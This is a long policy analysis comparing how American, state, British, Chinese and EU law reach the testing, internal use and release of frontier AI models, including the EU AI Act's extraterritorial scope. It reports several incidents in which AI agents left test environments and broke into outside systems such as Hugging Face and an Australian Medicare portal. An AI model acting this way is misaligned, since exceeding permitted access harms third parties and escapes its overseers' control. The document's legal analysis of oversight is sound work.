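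A real licensing law would probably treat developers better. Applicants could read the criteria and appeal a rejection, whereas Anthropic received a letter without specific reasons. The dispute is largely about procedure. Conner himself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent statutory process.

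### Bills before Congress

Several bills would put such a power into statute. None had become law by 4 December, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three most developed. Each of the three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

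- **The FRONTIER Act**, from the Democratic representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive. Independent organisations would verify what companies do, and there would be no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising the administration's current approach.
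- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and would let CAISI require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Only the SAFE draft would place a government tester on site before a company starts using its own model. Hashim and colleagues prefer it for its strength but criticize its timetable. The commerce secretary could almost at once issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

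Trahan introduced the first version of her bill in July with a Republican, Jay Obernolte, who in September still hoped for a committee hearing in November. Citing Trahan's office, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that this version would have federalised the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The revised bill does not override stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

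Other proposals are narrower. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) described the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, which would require developers to keep a means of shutting down their systems. The Stop Rogue AI Act, announced in September after the Hugging Face intrusion, would have the government write guidelines for identifying and monitoring AI agents. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

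### California, New York and Illinois

The only binding American rules written for frontier AI are state laws. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model they release. Every quarter, they must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from their internal use of models.

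From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act imposes nearly the same duties as California's law and adds a register. Before developing or operating a frontier model in New York, large developers must file a statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, and renew it every two years. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. California also protects certain employees who report dangers, but the RAISE Act does not, as Kwon and Casper note.

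From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of developers' compliance, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. The California and New York laws leave developers to assess themselves.

The penalties are small. PauseAI UK, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, compares them in a briefing for British politicians, *Simple summary of AI Safety laws*. It gives the maximum as $1 million in California, $1 million to $3 million in New York, and €15 million or 3% of turnover for providers of general-purpose models in the EU. According to the briefing, damages for actual harm would come separately, under ordinary liability law.

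California's definition of a critical incident is also narrow. It covers catastrophes (about 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage), injuries resulting from the theft of a model or loss of control over it, and cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal injured nobody, as far as anyone knows, and caused far less than a billion dollars of damage. Unless the model had deceived OpenAI in that way, the company probably had no duty under SB 53 to report the intrusion even to California, let alone to Australia.

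Whether these laws bind a developer in another state depends on their wording and on the constitution. SB 53 defines a developer by what it has trained, regardless of where it is. The RAISE Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state", so it applies to a Californian company that sells to New Yorkers but not to one that keeps its model out of the state. States have the right to set conditions on what people sell there. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a Californian ban on pork from closely confined pigs, although farmers raise nearly all of those pigs in other states. The same reasoning would help Illinois to demand audits from a developer with customers in Chicago, but it would help less with internal use, where there is no sale.

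California rarely has to ask whether it can enforce its rules on developers based elsewhere, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the state. The question matters more for a developer such as DeepSeek, which is based in China. California could declare DeepSeek bound by SB 53 but would have nobody within reach to fine.

President Trump has ordered the Justice Department to challenge "onerous" state AI laws in court. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, an executive order cannot override a state statute, so the laws stay in force unless a court blocks them.

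### How the laws miss internal use

SB 53 is unusual in mentioning internal use. The RAISE Act copies its rule that a developer must review its risk assessments before "extensive" internal use, and neither law defines "extensive". Kwon and Casper note that the word could refer to how long staff use a model, how many of them use it, or how much the company relies on its output. The public reports are due only when a model is released. If a model is used only internally, the state gets a quarterly summary and the public gets nothing specific to that model.

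Gradual changes after an assessment can also go unreported. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February, adding tools and training it on the company's own code. By March it may be far more capable, but the company decides which changes are large enough to report, and each daily adjustment looks minor. A product on sale changes less often because customers want a stable version.

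An authority can usually demand documents only from companies its law covers, but it needs information from those documents, namely what models a company has, to determine whether the law covers that company. New York's register will partly solve this problem, because the state will learn from it which developers to ask, though not what systems they run.

EU law reaches further on paper. The AI Act applies when someone puts an AI system into service "for own use", and Kwon and Casper argue that most internal uses of a general-purpose model would bring the model under the Act. They think the exemption for scientific research is too narrow to cover a company that uses AI to speed up its commercial development. Reporting on internal models is the weak point. Developers who follow the Code of Practice must give the AI Office a detailed report on a model when they place it on the market. For a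 purely internal model, the Office mainly receives a high-level description of the company's safety processes, plus reports of serious incidents.

In January 2026, before the summer's intrusions, Kwon and Casper worried that incident reports record failures but reveal little about the ordinary operations that lead to them. That concern has held up well. OpenAI's agents misused an internal tool in May and July, and the public heard of it only because an outside company later suffered a break-in. Kwon and Casper also concede that a remedy is hard to draft. Using a model to write code is both ordinary work and part of developing the next model, so a broad rule would burden harmless research and a narrow one would be easy to avoid.

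### Britain: tests without powers

AISI needs a company's agreement for any work on its models. The PauseAI UK briefing complains that developers can decline to take part, that AISI does not disclose its results and that companies can reject its findings. It cites Gemini 2.5 Pro, which London-based Google DeepMind released in 2025 without first giving AISI access, as the company confirmed to *Time*.

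Other British regulators can act within their own fields. For example, the medicines regulator can stop the sale of an unsafe AI medical device. The government has given regulators five principles to apply to AI but has not made them a statutory duty, and no regulator is responsible for general-purpose models.

The government announced in the King's Speech in July 2024 that it intended to regulate the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that legislation would make the voluntary agreements binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. No bill followed. PauseAI UK wants a stronger law, under which AISI would evaluate every model before release and could delay or block it. Drawing on a 2025 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, its briefing also proposes a statutory footing for AISI that would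 let it set and revise standards.

The power to compel companies would have fixed the Gemini case. It would do less for a model that an American company trains and uses only at home, since Britain has no authority over the model until the company wants to sell it there. A statute would also have to settle who reviews AISI, which ran the British test that went out of bounds in July. Giving the institute power over companies' tests would not change how its own tests are overseen.

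### China: binding clearance, mostly for content

China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect in August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads enforcement. A company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if it offers the mainland public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This requirement covers practically every public chatbot.

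The company first assesses itself against a technical standard and sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which runs its own tests before the national office decides. The procedure is officially called "filing", but it works as a licence because a company cannot lawfully launch its service without completing it. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed it.

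A technical document from 2024 shows what the assessment examines, and a national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks. The first group concerns content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to subvert the state, and the others include discrimination, infringement of people's rights and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The tests are quite specific:

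- The company keeps a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions.
- Human testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones, which discourages developers from making it refuse everything.
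- Checkers sample at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and 98% must pass.

None of these figures measures whether a model can break into a hospital's computers or help someone make a pathogen. A Chinese national standards committee published a governance framework in September 2025 that discusses the misuse of AI for weapons and the loss of human control, but it is guidance that companies don't have to follow before a launch.

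The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, so they do not cover testing or internal use. Separate rules on research ethics, in force since December 2023, do require an additional expert review of some research projects, including work on highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety or health risks. It is doubtful that a hacking test on a general-purpose model would need this review.

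The CAC has more power when a model is released than any American or British body has by statute. During an inspection, a provider must explain its training data and algorithms, and the authorities can order it to suspend the service. They can also have foreign services blocked for reaching Chinese users without complying. These powers are strict but mostly concern speech, so a developer could comply fully and still have a model that is dangerous for other reasons.

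### The five questions of review strength

| | Stages covered | Does it bind? | What the reviewer sees | Can it stop the activity? | Does it have the means? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Release | Review no, export orders yes | The model, if the developer agrees | Foreigners' access, by export order | NSA and CAISI have experts; CAISI had no permanent leader in November |
| California | "Extensive" internal use and release | Yes | Public plans, confidential summaries, incident reports | No, only fines | No laboratory for testing models |
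| New York, from 2027 | As in California, for models with a tie to the state | Yes | As in California, plus a register of developers | No, only fines | A new office in the financial regulator |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Compliance, once a year | Yes | Independent auditors check the developer | Not through the audit | Relies on outside auditors |
| UK | Whatever the developer agrees to, mostly before release | No | Working models, some with filters off | No | Yes, specialist testers |
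| China | Release to the mainland public | Yes | Self-assessment, the model's answers, training data on inspection | Yes, before and after launch | Yes for content; little public sign of tests for dangerous abilities |
| EU | Release, some internal use | Yes | Reports, and more on request | Yes, it can restrict or withdraw a model | The AI Office, still building up |

### One model, from first test to release

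Suppose a large developer finishes training a new model. In March it tests the model's hacking skills with its filters off and with access to the internet, and an agent breaks into a small firm's server and copies some files. Nobody gets hurt. In April 3,000 of the developer's engineers start using the model to write code and run experiments. In September the developer releases the model to the public.

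A developer in San Francisco can run the March test without telling anyone. The break-in probably falls short of a critical incident under SB 53, so the developer need not report it to California. The federal hacking statute covers people who break into computers intentionally, and nobody at the company did. The developer has promised under the White House Accord to prevent such an event, but no AI law requires it to notify the small firm.

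Californian law begins to matter in April. Most people would call use by 3,000 engineers extensive, so the developer should review its risk assessment before they start and cover internal use in its next quarterly summary. Because some of the engineers work in Manhattan, the company would also have to register with New York from 2027. Neither state would receive the test results from March. The federal government has no right to see anything at this stage, though CAISI may already have the model if the developer has chosen to share it.

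In September, the company can offer the model to federal reviewers for up to 30 days before its first outside partners get it. It can also refuse, but it may then receive a letter from the government. California requires the company to publish a report on the model. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois would check whether the company had followed that state's rules.

If the developer were in London, the law would require nothing of it in March or April, though a victim could sue. AISI might have helped with the hacking test and might know the model better than any regulator in California. If AISI found the model alarming in August, it could tell the company and ministers, but the company could still release the model in September.

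In Beijing, the March test and the April use would also go ahead without the CAC's involvement, unless the rules on research ethics applied. But in September the developer could not open the service to the mainland public until it had completed the filing. The examiners would ask the model hundreds of questions about politics, discrimination and similar topics. The published standard does not require them to check whether the model can break into a server, as it did in March.

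## How far EU law reaches AI built or tested elsewhere

A developer outside the European Union may also have to comply with the EU AI Act, even if it has no office there. The Act applies to foreign companies on three main grounds, each requiring some link to the EU. Sales there are an easy link to recognise, but it is much harder to say whether the Act covers a model that broke into someone else's computers while an American company was still testing it. The European Commission may soon have to argue that it does.

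### Placing AI on the European market

Article 2(1)(a) of the AI Act binds providers wherever they are based. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market under its own name. Placing it on the market means first supplying it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A Californian company that offers a free chatbot to Europeans is therefore a provider.

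The Act's reach is less clear when someone in the EU downloads a model published elsewhere. Suppose a Chinese company that never sought European customers publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone can use to run the model) on a public website, and a programmer in Warsaw downloads them. The Act probably covers the company if publishing the model serves its business, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models count publication in a public repository as one way of placing a model on the market. A university group that posts a model for other researchers has a better case that it isn't engaged in commerce.

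Article 2(1)(a) also applies to a company that puts an AI system "into service", which means supplying it for its intended purpose, either to a customer for first use or for the company's own use in the EU. The phrase covers AI systems but not models.

### Using AI in Europe

Article 2(1)(b) of the Act covers "deployers", organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, if they are established or located in the EU. A bank in Frankfurt that scores borrowers with an American AI system is a deployer.

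A foreign developer's internal use is a harder case. Suppose an American company gives an unreleased model to its engineers, forty of whom work in Dublin. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) gives several grounds for applying the Act. The company has arguably put a system into service for its own use in the EU, the Irish staff are arguably deploying it, and output from computers in America reaches people in Ireland.

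The rules for general-purpose models apply once a company places a model on the market, and this company has sold nothing. Apollo Research argues that the rules could still apply because engineers use the model as part of a working system, and recital 97 treats a model built into such a system as placed on the market. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, which courts use to interpret it. The same recital exempts models used in purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company whose engineers write its commercial software with the model would struggle to qualify for this exemption. Apollo Research still calls the matter an open question. These arguments would not be available if all the engineers worked in California.

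### Output used in Europe

Under Article 2(1)(c), the AI Act applies to providers and deployers outside the EU when "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". According to Recital 22, this rule is meant to prevent evasion. Without it, a Dutch company could send its customers' data to a contractor outside the EU, have the contractor run an AI system that would break the rules in the EU, and receive the results.

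The wording covers much more than that. Bartylla's *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It* distinguishes this kind of outsourcing from "offshoring", in which a foreign organisation uses the system abroad for its own purposes, such as when a company's head office outside Europe screens applicants for a European job.

Suppose a company in Singapore wants to hire a sales representative in Lisbon. Its software ranks 300 applications, and a manager in Singapore reads the top 20. The manager uses the ranking in Singapore, but it affects the 280 people who never get an interview, most of whom live in Portugal. One test for whether the output is used in the EU is whether the system puts anyone there at risk. Bartylla thinks this test is usually too broad and would first ask whether other EU law on the same risk, such as discrimination or data protection law, already applies. It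 very likely does here because the job is in Lisbon, so the output would count as used in the EU.

Now suppose the job is in Singapore and one of the 300 applicants lives in Lisbon. The Act would still apply under a test based on risk to the person. Under Bartylla's approach it probably would not, since the company did not direct its recruitment at Europe. Bartylla's result seems better, because otherwise any employer with an online application form would have to study European law. But no court has endorsed the approach, and it gives stranger results in other cases. If software abroad controls the cooling of a foreign data centre on which European hospitals rely, Bartylla would hold that the software's output is used only where the cooling happens, although a failure could endanger Europeans.

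The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) narrow the rule a little. They advise that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use of output in the EU should not by itself bind a foreign provider. But a foreign company that makes a deepfake advertisement for display in the EU is bound, because it directed the output there. The guidelines are not binding and concern only the duty to tell people about AI and AI-made content.

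*The EU AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Slaughter and May, objects that providers still do not know how to prove that a use was unauthorised, since other Commission guidance suggests that a ban in the terms of use may not be enough. On a literal reading, a single picture generated with AI in India and shared on social media in Italy could bring the maker of the software under the Act. The firm expects some providers to withhold features from European customers as a result. Bartylla would excuse a provider that had done everything reasonable to prevent use in the EU.

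### Why the output rule leaves out models

The output rule mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models. This makes sense because a model's output reaches the world through a system. The omission is probably also due to timing, since the rule was already in the Commission's 2021 draft and lawmakers added the chapter on general-purpose models later, after systems such as ChatGPT had appeared.

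The omission has a large effect on hazardous AI because the duties that address the gravest dangers, in Article 55, fall on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. These providers must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Suppose an American developer keeps its strongest model out of Europe, but a consultancy in New York uses a system built on it to prepare security reports for clients in Madrid. The consultancy may have duties as the system's deployer, and whoever built the system may have duties as its provider. But the developer has no duties under Article 55, because it has not placed the model on the EU market.

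An agent that attacks a European website from abroad raises the same difficulty. One could argue that its commands are "output used in the Union" because they change files on a European server. The guidelines' exclusion of unforeseeable use weighs against this, as does recital 22, which refers to output intended for use in the EU. Even if the argument succeeded, it would only bring in the rules for systems, few of which concern hacking. The Commission needs the rules for models, which apply only if a model is on the market.

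### Fines, postponed duties and representatives

The maximum fine depends on which rule a company breaks. For most companies, it is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover.

| Duties | When they apply | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as social scoring | Since February 2025, with two additions from 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
| General-purpose models | Since August 2025; the Commission can fine since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
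| Telling people about AI and AI-made content | Since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit and policing | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | Postponed by a year, to August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

The postponements come from the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments on which Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement in May 2026 and which took effect on 27 July. The National Law Review warned companies not to treat the amendments as a general pause, and they left the duties on general-purpose models in force. But the delay removes much of the output rule's practical effect for now. The Singaporean employer is using AI for a high-risk purpose, so even if the Act covers its recruitment in Lisbon, the main duties do not begin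 until December 2027.

A foreign provider of a general-purpose model or a high-risk system must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU. For models, the representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and gives the AI Office information on request. If the provider breaks its duties, the representative must end the arrangement and tell the Office why. Slaughter and May point out that the representative does more than receive mail. The requirement gives authorities someone in the EU who holds the documents but does not control the model. Small open-source developers are exempt unless their model carries systemic risk.

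### What the AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can request documents and information under Article 91. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, and may demand access through the developer's interface or to the source code to do so. Under Article 93 it can ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

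According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, a model provider that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer risks the full fine of 3% of turnover. The July amendments also gave the Office powers over AI systems built on their maker's own models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, including the power to inspect premises and interview people. Its inspectors could do this in Dublin, but they would need American consent to do it in San Francisco.

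The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set went to developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, later said it covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). These requests also covered outside testing and monitoring after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

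### The exclusions for research and testing

Two paragraphs of Article 2 exclude research from the AI Act. One of them, Article 2(6), covers AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Apollo Research, like Kwon and Casper, reads this exclusion narrowly. It draws an analogy with EU chemicals law, which separates laboratory science from work aimed at a product. On its reading, a model that simulates how a fruit fly walks would be excluded.

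Article 2(8), which matters more to the summer's incidents, exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models before they are placed on the market or put into service. Apollo Research reads the Act broadly on other points, but accepts that it does not apply to training a model or experimenting with it before the developer starts using or releases the model.

Under the paragraph's last sentence, the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines this as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. The definition is narrower than the literal phrase, which might describe any test in which an agent can act on the open internet.

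Article 60 sets out how a company can run such a test for high-risk systems. A company that wants to try recruitment software on real applicants, for example, must do the following:

- It submits a testing plan to the national authority and gets approval. Silence for 30 days counts as approval unless national law rules that out.
- It registers the test in an EU database, and if it is based outside the EU, it appoints a legal representative there.
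- It obtains the informed consent of the people involved, who can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Special rules apply to tests for law enforcement.
- It ends the test within six months, which it can extend once by another six.
- It makes sure that qualified people oversee the test and that they can reverse or disregard what the system decides.
- It reports serious incidents to the authority, and it must reduce the danger at once or suspend the test.

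This is one of the few regimes in which an authority reviews an AI test before it begins, and it resembles the rules for drug trials. Authorities can also inspect a test without notice. But lawmakers designed it for products such as recruitment software. A test of a general-purpose model's hacking skills does not fit, because the tester is not testing the model for its intended purpose and usually intends to keep it inside a simulation. The Australian Medicare case comes closer to fitting, because OpenAI gave its model ordinary research questions and access to live websites. But the purpose was to train and evaluate an experimental model, and the harm fell outside the EU.

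Even if a court treated one of these tests as real-world testing, only the exclusion in Article 2(8) would cease to apply. The Commission would still have to show a sale, use or output in the EU under Article 2(1) and identify a rule that the company broke.

### The Commission's argument about escaped models

The Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, an unnamed Commission official said, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model "escapes the testing environment and then it has an impact on the EU market". The official gave Hugging Face as the example. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) quoted the official in an October report on an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic, and the same words appear in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape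 to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The argument assumes that an escape ends the protected test. But Article 2(8) protects an activity rather than a place, and OpenAI's agents were arguably still engaged in that activity when they reached Hugging Face, because they were looking for information to use in the evaluation. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He added that the lawmakers never had rogue agents in mind.

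The official also assumes that an impact on the EU market is enough to bring a company under the Act. This is the weakest step, because Article 2(1) does not list effects as a ground. The official's reasoning is close to the effects doctrine. The EU could have based the Act on that doctrine, but modelled it on product law instead. The nearest ground in the text is putting a system into service, and Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to apply that to an agent that escapes during development. The definition supports him, because nobody supplied the agent to anyone and breaking into Hugging Face was not its intended purpose.

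An effect in Europe is easier to show for OpenAI than for Anthropic, because the Hugging Face incident affected customers in the EU. In Anthropic's case, the Commission has had to ask whether any of the three organisations is European.

EU product liability law gives little support to the comparison with a virus. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that manufacturers can defend themselves under the Product Liability Directive by arguing that a product left their control against their will. Gori asks whether that defence should be enough for AI, or whether regulators should look at what the developer did to prevent the escape. Under product liability law, an escape can therefore reduce a company's responsibility, whereas the Commission wants an AI's escape to increase it.

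### A better argument for the Commission

The Commission has also explained its position in other ways, which do not all agree. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* quotes its spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that the Act can be enforced "starting from the testing phase" if a provider loses control in a way that affects the internal market. The Commission told Soares that the duties of advanced-model providers run "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. On this last view, the Act applies even without an escape, because the developer should have been assessing the danger throughout.

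The Act supports the lifecycle view, as lawmakers evidently wanted some duties to begin before a model is released. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold for systemic risk, and it may learn this before training is complete.

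The two provisions can be reconciled if Article 55 applies only to models that a company releases in the EU, but covers how the company developed them. A developer would then be responsible for a reckless test even if it took place a month before launch. A model that never reached the EU market would have no provider in the Act's sense, so no duty would apply. A court might still find that this reading leaves too little of Article 2(8), since most of the testing that Article 2(8) protects concerns models that companies later release.

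It would also mean that EU law might cover some of the summer's cases but not others. When its agents entered Hugging Face, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which the US government had reportedly cleared for broad release by 8 July. If Sol was on sale in the EU by the time of the intrusion, the testing exclusion did not apply to it even on the lawyers' view, because the exclusion covers only what happens before a model reaches the market. The experimental model in the Medicare case was never meant for release, so EU law would not have covered it even if the portal had belonged to a French ministry. The German wiki case could present the same problem for the Commission, depending on which model was involved.

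Four members of the European Parliament argue that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development and leave Europeans "unprotected", according to The New Indian Express. One of them, Brando Benifei, led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. He also told Soares that the AI Office can already restrict or recall dangerous models on the EU market. Both statements can be true if Europeans are unprotected only from models that have not reached the market.

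Timing is another obstacle. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion. The Digital SME Alliance, a trade association, called this "an uncomfortable coincidence" in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. A company would probably argue that the Commission cannot fine it for conduct in July under a power that began in August. That objection would not cover failures that continued into August, such as a missing report or an outdated risk assessment.

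### From questions to formal proceedings

Failure to report may be the easiest violation to prove. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code of Practice, which says a developer should report a serious cyberattack involving its model within five days of learning of it. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a required report about an episode in May, in which its models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. By calling that report mandatory, the Commission has taken the position that some events during testing fall under the Act.

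Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon in November that the companies had reported other incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She partly excused the developers, saying they do not always know what their own agents have been doing. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models caused them and which took place in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Their replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

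On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Its sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This is closer to the lifecycle argument than to the theory about escapes, which suggests the Commission has noticed that the lifecycle argument is stronger. On 6 December, Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that, officially, the Commission had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies". No one has yet found that either company broke the Act. If the Commission fines them, they can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, and only the Court of Justice can settle what Article 2(8) means.

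### What the EU can compel from abroad

The Commission can collect a fine from assets in any member state and can restrict a model across a market of about 450 million people. OpenAI and Anthropic have European offices and many European customers, so they have a lot to lose by ignoring the Act. A company with no assets or sales in Europe has much less reason to obey. American courts generally will not enforce another government's fines, and requiring an authorised representative is unlikely to help, since a company that ignores the Act probably won't appoint one.

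The EU has longer experience of applying data protection law to foreign companies. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds them if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a facial recognition service for police forces. Between 2022 and 2024 the authorities of Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it about €90 million in total. Clearview, which had no office in the EU, replied that the GDPR did not apply to it. As far as is publicly known, it has not paid. The Dutch authority then examined whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable, which could expose them to enforcement if they travelled to Europe.

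Italy had more success with OpenAI, because the company wanted access to Italian customers. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company closed ChatGPT to users in Italy. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI had given users more information and a way to object to the use of their data for training.

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. In June the data protection commissioner of Berlin reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. Even when regulators could not make DeepSeek cooperate, they could put pressure on the companies that distributed its app.

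In these cases, people in Europe could use the product or the company had taken their data. Authorities have fewer ways to act against a hazardous test abroad, because there may be no app to remove and no customer to protect. If the developer sells other products in the EU, the Commission can threaten those sales. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin doubts that restricting a model after an incident would achieve much, since the provider can say it has fixed the problem or switched models. He told Soares that regulators should specify the precautions they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has dealt with the safety problems.

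Political pressure may also limit the Commission. Bloomberg noted that President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. American policy has also affected the Commission's access to models. After the US export order in June, it took months for the EU to test Anthropic's Mythos model, and an unnamed official admitted to AFP, in a story carried by The New Indian Express, that this could happen again. The AI Act entitles the Office to demand access from a developer, but an American company cannot lawfully comply if its government forbids the export.

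### Banned in the EU, legal to export

The Act does much less to control AI built in the EU for use elsewhere. Article 5 bans placing certain AI systems on the EU market, putting them into service or using them. The bans cover social scoring, building facial recognition databases by copying pictures indiscriminately from the internet, and most systems that infer workers' emotions. However, Article 2(1), which lists when the Act applies, does not mention exports (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*, as amended). A company in Lyon can therefore develop an emotion-monitoring system for factories, test it in its own laboratory and sell it to a factory owner on another continent, as long as nobody uses the system or its output in the EU.

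The European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 would have extended the AI Act to companies in the EU that supply banned systems abroad, but lawmakers deliberately left this clause out of the final text. Amnesty International had campaigned for such a rule after reporting in 2020 that companies in France, Sweden and the Netherlands had sold surveillance technology to Chinese buyers, including facial recognition equipment for Shanghai's police.

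An export ban would restrict only companies in the EU, which the EU has every right to regulate because they are on its territory. Governments that buy such technology might still object that a ban would let Brussels decide what their own laws should permit. Other EU rules fill a small part of the gap. The regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses, requires a licence to export some surveillance technology. It can also apply to unlisted items if the authorities tell an exporter that a buyer may use them for repression. But it works case by case and would not cover many systems banned under the AI Act. European chemicals law offers a model for a modest reform. Before a company exports certain chemicals that the EU has banned or severely restricted, the authorities must notify the importing country. The AI Act requires no such notice.

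## Regulatory arbitrage: moving to where the rules are weaker

Regulatory arbitrage means choosing where or how to act to fall under weaker rules while keeping the benefits of a stricter jurisdiction. Some companies, for example, keep their customers, engineers and investors in a strict jurisdiction and do the risky part of the work in a lenient one. This is nearly the reverse of the European company that works at home and sells a banned system abroad. The word "arbitrage" comes from finance, where a trader buys something in one market and sells it for more in another.

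### What counts as arbitrage

Under this definition, the rules of two places must differ, and that difference must be a reason for the company's choice. A rocket company that tests in a desert because it needs empty land is not practising arbitrage, even if the rules there are lax. Motive is the hardest part to prove, since a company usually has several reasons for choosing a site and seldom publishes them.

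Regulatory competition occurs when a state loosens its rules, or advertises how loose they are, to attract business. This often invites companies to engage in arbitrage, but companies can also exploit gaps that no legislature meant to offer, and a state can advertise without attracting any companies.

A company that leaves a stricter market gives up the benefits of operating there, so it is not practising arbitrage either. The legal scholars Lancieri and Bechtold and the computer scientist Edelson treat regulation as a game in which companies respond to a new rule by complying, evading it or withdrawing. Their example of withdrawal is Google, which left China rather than comply with its censorship laws and so lost the Chinese market.

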